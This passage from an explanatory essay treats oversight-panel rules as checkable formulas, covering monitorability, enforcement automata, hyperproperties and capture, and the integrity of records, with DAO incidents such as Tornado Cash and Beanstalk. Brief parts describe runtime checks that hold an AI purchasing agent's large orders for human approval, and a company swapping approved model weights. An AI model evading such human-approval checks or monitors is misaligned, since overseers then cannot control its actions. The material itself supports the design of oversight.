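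Pitt, Kamara, Sergot and Artikis drew this distinction in 2005, when they formalized a committee voting procedure in the event calculus. In this logic, a fact holds at a given time if an earlier event started it and no event in between ended it, much like SINCE in the formulas above. In *Engineering Norm-Governed Systems*, Artikis and Pitt explain a simplified version based on *Robert's Rules of Order*, an American manual of meeting procedure. A member proposes a motion, another seconds it, the chair opens the ballot, members vote, and the chair closes the ballot and declares the result.

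In this scheme, power is the ability to change the committee's official state. The chair has the power to open a ballot only after someone has seconded the motion. Voters have the power to vote only while the ballot is open and they have no earlier vote still in force. An attempt made without the power has no official effect, so a message sent to cast a vote before the ballot opens does not count as a vote.

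Permission is narrower than power. Once the ballot is open, the chair has the power to close it at any time, but has permission to do so only after a minimum period. Closing it early is still effective, so later votes don't count, but the chair may face a sanction. An obligation is something a person must do. For example, the chair is obliged to declare a motion carried if the votes for it outnumber those against.

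Artikis and Pitt run a small vote through the program. One member votes for the motion and two vote against it, then one opponent withdraws their vote and votes in favor. The motion has won 2–1, but the chair declares that it has lost. Because the chair had the power to declare a result, the vote is over and members can propose new motions. The program records a sanction against the chair.

The sanction leads to a penalty only if someone objects, because in *Robert's Rules*, as Artikis and Pitt put it, "anything goes unless someone objects". This is sensible for an honest committee but protects poorly against capture, since members who gain from a violation are unlikely to object. Software could raise objections automatically, but it would also raise them over harmless informalities that everyone present was happy to ignore.

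For the example panel, the difference between lacking power and lacking permission matters most when someone changes the rules. Suppose a change needs twelve votes, and only eleven members vote to lower the quorum from ten to eight. If they lack the power, the quorum is still ten, and a decision by eight members the following month is another violation. If they lack only permission, the quorum is now eight, and the software reports one violation on the day of the vote and none for later meetings of eight. The amendment formula is identical in both cases, so the specification has to state separately what happens when a vote falls short.

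On the example panel, the rules on quorum, majority and amendment define the panel's powers, so a decision that breaks them is void. The affiliation and publication rules create obligations, so late publication doesn't undo a decision, and a third member from the same company keeps a valid vote until someone removes that member.

### From legal text to a checkable condition

Real rules are rarely written in the same form as the example panel's. *SARC* (Besanson, 2026) describes how to turn legal text into software in four stages: an article of law, an obligation, a constraint and a check that runs while the system operates. The framework is for AI agents that act through software tools, but the method also suits panels.

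Besanson's main example starts from Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, which requires that people be able to oversee high-risk AI systems effectively. For an AI agent that buys supplies for a company, he interprets this as an obligation to hold any order of €50,000 or more until a designated person approves, changes or refuses it. If nobody answers within 600 seconds, the order fails. The rule is easy to write as a condition because software can read the type of action and the amount. The constraint has five parts: its legal source, its class (whether a violation is forbidden, penalized or referred to a human), the condition itself, the point at which the software checks it, and the response.

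The EU panel's rules on publication can take the same route:

| Part | Entry for the EU panel |
|---|---|
| Source | Article 12: the secretariat publishes the panel's opinions "without undue delay" |
| Class | A matter for a human, since software cannot undo a delay |
| Condition | 14 days have passed since the panel gave an opinion, and the record shows neither publication nor a claim of confidentiality |
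| Point of checking | Once a day |
| Response | Alert the chair and the secretariat |

The confidentiality exception is in the regulation, but a program can check only whether someone claimed it, not whether the claim was justified. The 14 days are invented, because the regulation gives no number, and the figures of €50,000 and 600 seconds appear nowhere in Article 14. Besanson leaves such choices to the organization and its lawyers, and accepts that legal scholars disagree about how to derive an obligation from an article, so only the steps after that are mechanical.

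Besanson tested the framework on a simulated purchasing task with 50 random starting points. When the conditions were exact, the agents took no forbidden actions, but violations rose as he introduced errors into the conditions or the enforcement. The test took the meaning of the rules as given, so it doesn't show that people can translate them into conditions correctly. He warns that a system can pass every check against a specification that misreads the law. He recommends that each condition have an owner, an approval record, a start date and a history of changes, so that it stays consistent with the law as courts reinterpret it.

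The UN resolution contains both kinds of text, almost side by side. It allows no more than two selected candidates of the same nationality, and this translates directly:

```
FORALL c. (COUNT m. selected(m) AND national(m, c)) ≤ 2
```

At most two selected candidates may be nationals of the same country. Anyone can check this rule against a list, such as the one in IISD's *UN Secretary-General Proposes Experts to Serve on Scientific Panel on AI*, where Germany and the United States each have two nominees. A drafter would still have to decide how to count dual nationals.

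The same resolution requires "balanced geographic representation", but that phrase doesn't determine a formula, so someone has to choose the regions and the numbers. Dividing the 40 seats equally among the UN's five regional groups would give each group eight. Allocating them by number of member states would give about eleven to Africa, which has 54 of the 193. Allocating them by population would favor Asia. Each is a defensible reading of "balanced", and a panel that satisfies one can fail the others.

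Diplomats negotiated over which characteristics of the members to count. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a June draft of the resolution, mentioned geographic and gender balance but set no numerical limit. The next draft allowed at most two people of the same nationality, the 17 July draft limited shared affiliation instead, and the final resolution limits both. The June draft also only *encouraged* candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, while the later ones *required* it. In the terms of the voting protocol, this change created an obligation, which a program needs before it can detect a violation.

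The EU regulation went further in replacing words with numbers. Its preamble calls for "fair geographical representation", and its articles turn this into the limits of one to three experts per country and the four-fifths rule. For gender, the European Commission must ensure balance only "to the extent possible", but between two equally qualified candidates it must prefer the one from the underrepresented gender. A program could check that preference once someone had judged the candidates equally qualified, but an appointing official could avoid the rule by judging one of them slightly better.

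A precise number can also depend on a vague condition. The AI Office has two weeks to process a formal warning, counted from when it receives the *complete* warning. At any time before it decides, the office may require more information, and the warning does not count as complete until that information arrives. A program can measure the two weeks but cannot determine whether the office needed the information or wanted more time.

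### Terms left vague on purpose

Some lawyers would object to formalizing these rules because vague terms are often vague on purpose. *Implementing Computational Law in Wolfram Language for the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) accepts this for words such as "reasonable", "good faith" and "material". The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called this feature of law its open texture, and it lets judges respond to circumstances that the drafters did not foresee. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly says that flexible language is useful when the future is uncertain. This applies to AI, where a list of conflicts of interest written in 2020 might not have mentioned free access to computing power.

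Vagueness also makes a rule harder to evade. The company that funds three institutes can get around a limit of two members per employer by seating two people from each. If the rule instead said the panel must be "independent of industry", an honest appointing authority could look at the six members together and refuse. But an authority that the company had already captured could use the same words to approve the six, or to keep out a critic. To address this danger, American courts can strike down laws too vague to guide behavior or prevent arbitrary enforcement.

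The usual reply is to formalize only part of each rule. *A Logical Method for Policy Enforcement over Evolving Audit Logs* (Garg, Jia and Datta, 2011) shows how to do this for HIPAA, the American medical privacy law. It divides the law's basic conditions into objective ones, which a program can check against a log, and subjective ones, which a person must judge. For example, a hospital may send a patient's records to the police if it believes the patient's death was suspicious. A log can show that the hospital sent the records, but not what it believed. The paper's algorithm checks every condition it can and returns a shorter formula containing the rest.

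The EU panel's ban on contracts with AI providers that could affect an expert's independence shows how this works. A breach has two parts:

```
contract(m, p) AND could_affect_independence(m, p)
```

The condition holds when expert *m* has a contract with provider *p* and that contract could affect *m*'s independence. If the record reliably shows no contract, the condition is false and nobody needs to assess the second part. If the record shows a contract, a human only has to decide whether this contract with *p* could affect *m*'s independence.

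How much a program can settle depends on the law. Of the 881 basic conditions in the part of HIPAA that Garg and colleagues formalized, 578 were subjective. They estimated that a program could also settle 402 of these if hospitals made modest changes, such as standardizing their message formats. That would leave 176 conditions, a fifth of the total, for people to judge. Of the 84 clauses, 17 would then need no human judgment, and another 24 would be at least 80% automatic. In six clauses, the program could settle nothing. They reached these figures by counting conditions. They had not yet built the system and had no data on how often each clause comes up.

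A judgment may have an objective structure even when its substance is subjective. *Closing the Loop* (2026) suggests that software could check whether a legal argument covers all the required factors in the right order. The example panel has to publish its reasons, and a program could confirm that they address safety, cost and each written objection, although a captured panel could pass this check with a poorly argued paragraph on each.

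*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) recommends keeping the original legal text in force alongside any coded version and interpreting it as law ordinarily is, so that the code does not have to express the rule's whole meaning. An oversight panel would then have both a limit of two members per employer and a general duty of independence. Software would check the limit, and people would judge whether arrangements like the three institutes breach the duty.

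People still have to answer the questions that the software refers to them. On the EU panel, the secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, identifies and manages conflicts of interest. Software cannot make the secretariat's answers impartial, but it can log each one with a name, date and reason, so that an outsider could later count how often the secretariat decided that a contract with an AI company did no harm.

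## Deciding which rules a monitor can settle and which it can enforce

A monitor cannot always settle a rule, even a precise one. For example, no record can show that a panel has violated the rule "The panel answers every complaint eventually" while the panel is still operating, because a missing answer might arrive tomorrow. Other rules are easy to settle but impossible to enforce, because software can detect a violation only after it has happened. Computer scientists have worked out where both limits lie. They were studying programs and networks, but most of their results require only a record of events, so they apply to panels too.

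### What a finite record can settle

A monitor reads a finite record, but a rule covers the panel's whole history, including what hasn't happened yet. The monitor therefore has to allow for every way the record could continue. *Towards Partial Monitoring* (Ferrando and Cardoso, 2021) defines the three verdicts on this basis. A rule is "satisfied" if every possible continuation satisfies it, "broken" if none does, and "undecided" otherwise. *Runtime Verification* (Bollig, 2026) expresses the same idea in terms of knowledge, so that the verdict is undecided as long as someone who has seen the record cannot know whether the rule holds.

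Let *L* be the set of all histories that satisfy the rule, *u* a finite record and *w* an infinite continuation of it. In *Monitorability of ω-regular languages*, Bauer (2010) calls *u* a bad prefix if *uw* lies outside *L* for every *w*, so that nothing later can undo the violation. A good prefix is one for which *uw* lies in *L* for every *w*, so that nothing later can break the rule.

| Kind of rule | Definition | Example |
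|---|---|---|
| Safety | Every history that violates the rule has a bad prefix | The panel never adopts a proposal with fewer than ten members present |
| Co-safety | Every history that satisfies the rule has a good prefix | The panel elects a chair at some point |
| Liveness | No finite record is a bad prefix | The panel answers every complaint eventually |
| Monitorable | Every finite record has a finite continuation that makes it a good or a bad prefix | The first two examples, but not the third |

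All safety properties are monitorable, because a verdict is reachable from any record. If some continuation of the record would violate the rule, the resulting history has a bad prefix, so finitely many further events could lead to the verdict "broken". If no continuation would violate the rule, the record is already a good prefix and the verdict is "satisfied". The same reasoning, with the roles of violation and satisfaction reversed, covers co-safety properties.

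Many liveness properties are not monitorable. The complaints rule has no bad prefix, because the panel could still answer every complaint, and no good prefix, because a new complaint could arrive and go unanswered. The verdict therefore stays "undecided" whatever the panel does. Some liveness properties are monitorable, such as the rule that a chair must be elected at some point. This rule is also a co-safety property, so a monitor can confirm it but never find it broken.

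A deadline solves the problem. If the panel must answer every complaint within 30 days, a record that runs past the thirtieth day without an answer is a bad prefix, so the rule is a safety property. In *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics*, Amara, Foughali and colleagues (2026) generalize this. They prove that a monitor can catch every violation of a timed rule, however deeply nested its conditions, roughly as long as every requirement that something happen has a time limit. The logics they study don't include counts, but the counts in the example panel's formulas cover only what is already in the record. All six of the panel's rules are therefore safety properties, though the publication rule is one only because of its 14-day limit.

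The deadline also changes the rule, because an answer on day 31 would satisfy the original but breaks the new version. A panel in a hurry can meet the deadline with a form letter. A panel with a fixed closing date would not need the added deadline, since "eventually" would mean "before the panel closes".

Rules that combine several demands are harder to classify. Suppose a panel must elect a chair at its first meeting and must always meet again eventually after that. If the first meeting ends without a chair, the rule is broken. If the panel elects one, no later event can settle the rule, because the panel could always meet again or stop meeting. Bauer counts such a rule as not monitorable. He also shows that no simple test of a formula's wording identifies all the monitorable ones. Ferrando and Cardoso would still use the rule, with a partial monitor that detects when it can no longer reach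 a verdict and stops. An oversight panel's monitor should also alert someone when it stops, so that they can check the rest of the rule by hand.

Researchers also disagree about what "monitorable" should mean. In *An Operational Guide to Monitorability*, Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues (2019) give the example of a rule that failure never occurs and success eventually does. For a panel, this might mean that no member ever hides a contract and that the panel eventually publishes a final report. The rule is monitorable in Bauer's sense, because the discovery of a hidden contract could reveal a violation at any time. Stricter definitions require a monitor to catch every violation. They exclude this rule, because a monitor would never report a panel whose members were all honest but whose report never appeared. Buyers of monitoring software should therefore ask which guarantee it offers. Drafters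 can avoid the problem by writing the two demands as separate rules and giving the report a due date.

### A monitor run through ten events

Suppose a monitor checks four rules for the example panel:

- **Quorum:** at least ten members are present whenever the panel adopts a proposal.
- **Chair:** the panel elects a chair at some point.
- **30 days:** the panel answers every complaint within 30 days.
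- **Eventually:** the panel answers every complaint eventually.

The monitor stores who is present, which complaints are open and when each answer is due. It updates this state as events arrive, so it doesn't need to reread the whole record after each one.

| | Event | State afterwards | Quorum | Chair | 30 days | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 March: ten members arrive | 10 present, no complaints open | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
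| 2 | 2 March: the panel elects a chair | 10 present, no complaints open | Undecided | **Satisfied** | Undecided | Undecided |
| 3 | 2 March: complaint A arrives | 10 present, A due 1 April | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 4 | 2 March: one member leaves | 9 present, A due 1 April | Undecided | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 5 | 2 March: the panel adopts a proposal | 9 present, A due 1 April | **Broken** | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
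| 6 | 2 March: the other nine leave | 0 present, A due 1 April | Broken | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 7 | 20 March: the panel answers A | 0 present, no complaints open | Broken | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 8 | 25 March: complaint B arrives | 0 present, B due 24 April | Broken | Satisfied | Undecided | Undecided |
| 9 | 25 April: clock entry | 0 present, B overdue | Broken | Satisfied | **Broken** | Undecided |
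| 10 | 4 May: the panel answers B | 0 present, no complaints open | Broken | Satisfied | Broken | Undecided |

"Satisfied" and "broken" are final verdicts. The chair could resign on 3 March without changing the second verdict, and the late answer on 4 May doesn't change the third. Aceto and colleagues treat this as a defining feature of a monitor, which reaches a verdict after finitely many events and never withdraws it. Taken literally, this would make the quorum monitor useless after 2 March, so practical tools report each violation separately and keep monitoring.

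The ninth event only records the time. Without it, a monitor that checks only the panel's actions would not have detected the missed deadline until 4 May, when the answer arrived. If the panel had stopped logging, the monitor would never have detected it. A record therefore needs regular time entries from a source the panel doesn't control.

### Blocking a violation

Enforcement requires more than a verdict, because software has to act before the violation happens. *Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) models this with security automata. A security automaton is a simple machine that runs alongside a program and checks, before each step, whether its current state allows that step. If so, the step goes ahead and the automaton updates its state. If not, the automaton stops the program. In one of Schneider's examples, the policy forbids a program from sending messages after it has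 read a file. The automaton starts in a state that allows both actions. When the program first reads a file, the automaton moves to a state that doesn't allow sending.

For the quorum rule, the state is the set of members present, and the automaton allows a decision to be registered only when that set has at least ten members. This works if a decision has no effect until the software registers it. Nine members can still vote, but the software won't register the result.

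Schneider proved that mechanisms of this kind can enforce only safety properties, because they cannot base a refusal on what might happen later and must refuse after finitely many steps. But some safety properties are unenforceable. For example, a rule that nobody may wait more than a set number of seconds for a resource is a safety property, but no mechanism can enforce it because none can stop time from passing.

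Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general test. They divide events into controllable ones, which the mechanism can prevent, and ones it can only observe, such as clock ticks. A mechanism that works by stopping the system cannot enforce a rule if an event it can only observe can turn a compliant record into a violation. One of their examples forbids anyone to log in for three time units after a failed attempt. The mechanism cannot prevent the failure or speed up the clock, but it can refuse the login, so the rule is enforceable. Another example requires a delivery within three time units of each request. This rule is not enforceable, because a clock tick completes the violation and the mechanism cannot prevent the tick.

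*Edit Automata* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2003) studies mechanisms that can stop a system, suppress a single action or insert a missing one. Suppression suits a panel better than a full stop, because the software can reject one decision and let the meeting continue. Insertion helps with some deadlines. If the software holds the voting record, it can publish the votes itself on the fourteenth day, but it cannot publish reasons that nobody has written.

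*Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) uses a similar division for European privacy law, labeling each event by whether software can observe, suppress or cause it. Applied to the example panel, with the complaints rule added, this gives:

| Rule | What completes a violation | What software can do |
|---|---|---|
| Quorum, majority, amendment | Registration of a decision | Refuse to register it |
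| 15 seats | Registration of a sixteenth member | Refuse to register the member |
| Affiliation limit, checked on joining | Registration of the new member | Refuse to register the member |
| Affiliation limit, checked at every moment | A merger or a change of job | Report it |
| Votes published within 14 days | Passage of time | Publish them |
| Reasons published within 14 days | Passage of time | Send reminders, then report it |
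| Complaints answered within 30 days | Passage of time | Send reminders, then report it |

Drafters can make a rule enforceable by narrowing what it covers, as the two versions of the affiliation limit show. The version that covers later job changes is unenforceable because software cannot stop a company from hiring a panel member. A panel could adopt both versions. Checking or enforcing either one depends on correct information about events, which Hublet, Basin and colleagues make the developers' responsibility in *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*.

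No mechanism in the table can make members attend. The software could put pressure on them, for instance by blocking new decisions from being registered while a complaint is overdue. Schneider describes a similar arrangement in which a seller who has taken a payment has only one permitted action, which is to deliver the service. But the seller can still choose not to act, and a panel could do the same.

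Inaction may be what a captured member wants. Under a rule that lets a company launch an AI model unless the panel objects, six members can prevent an objection by staying home. The panel then lacks a quorum, so the software correctly refuses to register any objection and the launch goes ahead. If every launch needed a registered approval instead, the same boycott would stop the launch, but opponents of a harmless model could use the tactic too. Whether halting a panel is cautious therefore depends on what happens when the panel doesn't act, whereas halting a computer program is usually the cautious choice.

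Ligatti and colleagues set two standards for enforcement. Soundness requires that everything the mechanism lets through obeys the rule, and transparency requires that it leave compliant behavior alone. Software that rejected every decision would be sound for a quorum rule, but it would also block valid decisions, which could suit a company that wanted no oversight. Tests of a panel's software should therefore include valid decisions it must accept as well as invalid ones it must refuse.

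### Tools and their speed

Software for checking first-order temporal rules already exists, and speed is unlikely to be a problem for a panel. *Reelay* (2026) reports that its monitor took an average of about 1 to 15 microseconds per event across nine tests of such rules. DejaVu, an older tool, took between 4 and 37 microseconds and failed to finish one of the tests. At 15 microseconds per event, a panel that logged 10,000 events a year would need 0.15 seconds of computing time annually.

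*RyBench* (2026) tested MonPoly, a tool with notation similar to the panel's formulas, on runs of 200,000 events arriving at 100,000 a second. Delays were consistently longer for a rule that required a response within a time limit. To check deadlines, a monitor has to keep track of every open request, but a panel is unlikely to have more than a few hundred.

The rules a tool can express matter more than its speed. According to *A Variety of Request-Response Specifications* (2025), MonPoly accepts operators that look forward in time as well as back, whereas DejaVu accepts only those that look back. Drafters can often rewrite a forward-looking rule as a backward-looking one. For example, instead of requiring publication within the next 14 days, the rule can say that no decision may be more than 14 days old and still unpublished. MonPoly sometimes rejects a formula as not monitorable, and the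 reason can be hard to find, so a committee secretary would probably need a specialist's help. MonPoly can also check existing logs, as Basin, Krstić and colleagues explain in *Correct and Efficient Policy Monitoring, a Retrospective*, so an auditor could use it on a panel's past records.

A monitor can contain mistakes. Schneider and Traytel wrote a monitor based on a simplified version of MonPoly's algorithm and proved it correct (*Formalization of a Monitoring Algorithm for Metric First-Order Temporal Logic*, 2019). When they compared it with other tools on random inputs, they found several errors in the faster, unproved ones. Running two or three tools on the same log is a simple precaution. In *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026), MonPoly, its formally verified version and DejaVu all reported 347 violations on the same log. Such agreement makes a programming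 error unlikely, but the formula may still misstate the rule.

Tools for enforcement are less mature. *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (Hublet, Lima and colleagues, 2025) presents EnfGuard, which accepts rules with counts. EnfGuard can also issue commands at any time, not only in response to an event, which a panel would need in order to publish votes automatically just before a deadline.

### Why one record cannot settle capture

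Each history passes or fails the rules discussed so far by itself. Clarkson and Schneider (2009), in *Hyperproperties*, studied conditions on a set of possible histories taken together, which they called hyperproperties. Mathematically, an ordinary rule is the set of histories that comply with it, while a hyperproperty is a set of sets of histories.

A standard example from computer security is noninterference, which requires that the actions of users with access to secrets make no difference to what other users see. One history cannot show whether this holds, since it depends on what the others would have seen if the secret actions had not taken place. A related condition, observational determinism, requires that any two runs with the same public input look the same to an ordinary user. Finkbeiner (2025), in *Logics and Algorithms for Hyperproperties*, writes it as a formula about pairs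 of runs. Adapted to a panel, it would be:

```
FORALL h, k. same_cases(h, k) IMPLIES same_decisions(h, k)
```

Here *h* and *k* are any two possible histories of the panel. If the panel receives the same cases and evidence in both, it makes the same decisions in both, whatever interests its members have.

This leads to an argument about what a monitor can establish:

1. To call a decision captured is to say that it would have been different if the members' interests had been different and everything else had been the same.
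2. That statement compares two histories, the actual one and one that never happened.
3. The panel's record describes only the actual one.
4. A captured panel and an independent panel can leave identical records, and a monitor gives identical records the same verdict.
5. So no monitor that reads only this record can settle whether a decision was captured.

The argument is an inference from the definitions. Clarkson and Schneider wrote about computer systems and did not discuss oversight bodies.

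Suppose 13 members vote 8–5 to let a company launch a model, and two of the eight have consulting contracts with that company. The decision was captured if both would have voted against the launch without the contracts, making the vote 6–7. It wasn't captured if both found the safety evidence convincing and would have supported the launch anyway. Even a complete and accurate record would show the same votes and contracts in both cases, and a secret ballot would reveal even less. Better records could reveal an undisclosed payment, but not whether the contracts changed these votes.

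The first premise is the easiest to dispute. One could argue that a panel is captured whenever a company pays some of its members, however they would otherwise have voted. A monitor could check that definition from a list of contracts, but a sound decision would then count as captured whenever one of the company's consultants supported it. The premise must also be worded so that the comparison removes all the payments together. If a company pays ten members when eight votes are enough, no single payment changes the outcome.

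Rules on conflicts of interest avoid the comparison by demanding more than independence requires. If no member has any tie to an AI company, such ties cannot sway a decision, and a monitor can check for them one record at a time. Schneider noted that mechanisms for stopping leaks of secret information also enforce a stricter rule that implies there is no leak.

Courts routinely decide such questions from a single history, but they also use knowledge that isn't in the record. If a member writes to a friend, "I only voted for it because they pay me", few people would wait for a second history, because they know how people behave and why they confess. *Gray-box Monitoring of Hyperproperties* (Stucki, Sánchez and colleagues, 2019) shows that outside knowledge can also help a monitor in principle. If the monitor has a model of what the system could have done, it can settle some hyperproperties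 that it otherwise couldn't. A program's code can provide that model, but nobody has a comparable model of a committee.

### Using repeated cases as comparisons

The best reply to the argument that one history isn't enough is that a panel could try to produce more. It might decide the same case twice, once with the company's name on the file and once without, or have two groups of members decide it separately. The conclusion about a single record still holds, but this is a way around it.

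Whether a monitor can detect a violation depends on how the rule is worded. Stucki and colleagues contrast two kinds of requirement. The first kind requires any two histories to agree on something. Two records that disagree are enough to show a violation, although no number of matching records can prove compliance. The rule "Any two groups that receive the same file reach the same decision" is of this kind. The second kind requires only that every history have some matching counterpart. A monitor often cannot detect even a violation of such a rule, because the counterpart might be a history that nobody has seen. One example is "For every decision by members with ties, members without ties could have made the same one," which no collection of records could show had been broken.

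Comparing the groups' decisions is relatively easy. With a fixed number of groups, the rule can cover just those groups instead of all possible histories, and *Centralized vs Decentralized Monitors for Hyperproperties* (Aceto, Achilleos and colleagues, 2024) shows how to generate monitors that read several histories in parallel and catch every violation of a broad class of such rules.

Getting comparable decisions is much harder. The groups must see the same evidence and must not consult each other. They should differ in their ties to the company and in little else, which in practice means assigning members at random from a pool large enough to include people with and without those ties. Blinding the members requires files that don't reveal the developer, but an expert may recognize a leading AI model from its test results alone. If the same members decide a case twice, they must not remember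 it, and people can't be reset to an earlier state as a program can.

Honest experts also disagree, so a single mismatch proves little. The formula for the panel would count any difference between two groups as a violation, even if one group found the evidence less convincing. A more realistic rule would compare how often each group sides with the company. Clarkson and Schneider's framework allows such a rule, since one of their hyperproperties limits the average response time over all of a system's runs.

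Comparing average approval rates requires many cases. Suppose members without ties approve half of all launches and members with ties approve 70%. Detecting this difference with 80% probability at the 5% significance level would take about 90 decisions from each group. If each group decided ten cases a year, the test would take nine years, and by then the members and the technology would have changed. Small decisions, such as whether to request a document, come up more often and would give faster results, but a company may have no reason to influence them.

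Even a clear result could show only a general pattern across the panel, such as members with ties approving more launches than members without them. It would not identify which launches the panel approved because of those ties.

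## Making sure the record matches what happened

A monitor checks only the record of a meeting, so if nobody logs a member's departure, it can miss that the meeting no longer has a quorum. Every rule depends on facts that somebody has to supply, and that person may have a reason to falsify them.

| Fact | Rules that need it | Usual source | How it could be false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who a member is | All that count members | Appointing authority | One person uses two names, or acts for someone else |
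| Who pays a member | Affiliation | The member | The member omits a contract |
| Who is present | Quorum, majority, amendment | Secretary | The log lacks a departure |
| What the panel voted on | Majority, amendment | Author of the proposal | The text and its effect differ |
| How each member voted | Majority, amendment | Voting software or secretary | The log has the wrong vote |
| When the panel published | Publication | Secretariat | Someone backdates a document |

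### One person under several names

False identities do the most damage where a rule rewards breadth of support. The voting gate that Chandra and colleagues designed for AI agents is such a rule, because it works with the square roots of contributions. In the earlier example, the five supporters count as 100, and the one objector, who gives 36 units, counts as 36. If the objector splits the same money over three names, with 12 units each, the objection counts as:

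(√12 + √12 + √12)² = 9 × 12 = 108

The objector now outweighs the supporters without spending more. In general, splitting a sum equally over *k* names multiplies its weight by *k*. With the start margin of 50 from the earlier example, two names would be enough to keep the agent from starting, since the objection would count as 72 and the supporters would lead by only 28.

Supporters can use the same trick. One person who splits 20 units evenly across five names leaves the same record as five people who give 4 each, so a monitor that reads only the contributions cannot tell the two cases apart. Chandra and colleagues leave verifying identities to some other system.

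DAOs usually avoid the problem by counting tokens instead of people. Anyone can open many addresses on a blockchain. In *SoK*, a survey of attacks on DAOs, Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues (2024) give this as the reason for issuing governance tokens. Someone who splits 36 tokens among thirty accounts still has 36 votes, but wealthier people can buy more tokens and so get more votes.

The other defense is to check who people are. Arbitrum, a network that processes transactions and settles them on the Ethereum blockchain, has a security council of 12 people and firms that can change its software in an emergency. Token holders elect the council, and the Arbitrum Foundation screens the candidates. OpenZeppelin, a security company, has a seat on the council. Its *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations* warns that attackers could run for election under fabricated personas. Identity checks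 help against that, but they cannot establish that a member acts independently, because a real person may be a proxy for somebody else.

OpenZeppelin proposed letting at most three council members be known to the public only by an alias. The 12-member council needs nine signatures to act, so even if one person were behind all three aliases, the other nine members could still act. *The Amended Constitution of the ArbitrumDAO* contains no such limit.

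Publishing names could also put members at risk, since OpenZeppelin lists physical coercion of members among the dangers. L2BEAT analyzes and rates networks like Arbitrum and votes in the council's elections. According to its *Security Council Elections*, it prefers members with public identities because they have a reputation to lose, but makes exceptions for a few people with well-known pseudonyms.

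Software can also count a real person twice. Trail of Bits' code review *Offchain Labs Security Council Update* (2025) found that a function for replacing a nominee did not check whether the new nominee was already on the list, so the same nominee could appear more than once. The example panel's formulas have a similar weakness if the record identifies members by account and one member has two accounts.

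An AI panel of 15 publicly appointed experts is unlikely to seat one person twice. Invented people are a greater danger when a panel counts responses to a public consultation. Among the members, the more likely problem is that someone is acting as a proxy for someone else, and detecting this requires information about who employs and pays the member.

### Who a member works for

Arbitrum DAO's constitution recommends that voters elect no more than three council members associated with one entity or group of entities. Three is the most seats an organization can hold without being able to block actions on its own, because an action needs nine signatures and four refusals would leave only eight.

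The constitution describes the limit as "best practice". It also says that code enforces only some of its rules, although all are equally binding. Arbitrum DAO's *Security Council*, a shorter guide, repeats that voters "should" elect no more than three members from one organization. Neither document says what happens if they elect a fourth. To have software apply the limit, a drafter would have to decide whether the fourth member's election is void or merely a violation.

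L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* uses a different test. It requires a council to have at least eight participants and a 75% threshold, and it counts all addresses that belong to the same entity as one participant. The threshold is the smallest number of entities that could produce the required signatures, as a share of all the entities on the council. Suppose one company held three of Arbitrum's 12 seats. The council would have ten entities, and seven of them could produce the nine required signatures, with three from the company and one from each of six others. Seven out of ten is 70%, so the council would fail L2BEAT's test even though it satisfies Arbitrum's own limit.

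At least 26% of a council's members must also be independent of the team that develops the network, according to Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest*. On a council of 12, this means four members, just enough to stop the other eight from acting alone. Another network, Base, requires each council member to represent a separate entity and pass screening that includes a background check, according to Base's *Security Council*.

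All of these rules are easy to calculate once someone has established who belongs to which entity. L2BEAT's *Arbitrum One* page shows how much of this work software can do by itself. It logs changes to the network's programs, voting thresholds and delays. Arbitrum DAO changed its election rules on 31 August 2026. L2BEAT's entry of 7 September recorded that candidates needed support from 0.1% of the votable tokens, down from 0.2%, that elections would now take place every 12 months, and that the constitution had a new hash. A hash is a short string that a program computes from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different one.

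For information about people, L2BEAT relies on the Arbitrum Foundation's published list of which member controls which address. L2BEAT calls the question of whether members are "sufficiently decentralized" "fundamentally subjective", so its staff judge each council individually. In October, the written profile on L2BEAT's page still gave members' terms as one year, although the DAO had extended them to two in August and the log on the same page included the new election schedule. L2BEAT had put a warning at the top of the page that some information might be outdated.

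Identifying conflicts of interest also requires human judgment. Under Arbitrum's constitution, voters should not elect anyone whose conflicts, such as ties to a direct competitor, would prevent them from acting in the DAO's interest. As a voter, L2BEAT wanted to limit support for candidates connected to Offchain Labs, which built Arbitrum. It had to look into each candidate's background because a blockchain address doesn't show where someone has worked.

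An AI oversight panel could check its members' declarations against a second source. A regulator could require AI companies to file a list of payments to panel members, and software could compare that list with what the members declared. A contract would then stay hidden only if both sides left it out, but both may benefit from keeping it secret, and a payment through a foundation might appear on neither list. The comparison also can't show whether a member who declares everything truthfully is independent.

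### What the members voted on

In May 2023, an attacker took over the DAO behind Tornado Cash, a service that obscures where cryptocurrency came from, by changing a proposal after it had passed. According to Feichtinger and colleagues, the attacker bought governance tokens and submitted a proposal that closely resembled one the DAO had accepted before. Voters approved the new proposal, which, unlike the earlier one, contained a self-destruct function. The attacker used this function to delete the approved program, replaced it with a malicious one and withdrew governance tokens from the DAO.

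A monitor that checked only the quorum and the majority would have found nothing wrong, because the vote itself was valid. It would also have needed to check whether the program that ran was the one voters had approved. Storing a hash of the program when voting begins would allow this check, as long as the software blocks any program with a different hash.

Arbitrum's voting software stores a proposal's full instructions at submission. L2BEAT notes that the bytes people voted on are the bytes that run, with no human step in between. But an instruction may start another program, and if someone can replace that program, the same bytes will have a different effect. The hash therefore has to cover everything the instruction relies on.

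The same gap exists when an oversight panel approves an AI model. A company could submit one version for testing, win approval and release another. A hash of the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it responds, would expose the substitution. The hash would not reveal changes to the instructions or tools the company gives the model, and it would flag every harmless update, so the panel would need a rule for which changes require a new vote.

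A proposal's description can also be false from the start. In April 2022, a proposal to the DAO Beanstalk was described as a donation to Ukraine but took the DAO's assets. To catch this, someone would have had to compare the description with what the code would do. A hash would not have helped, because the code never changed.

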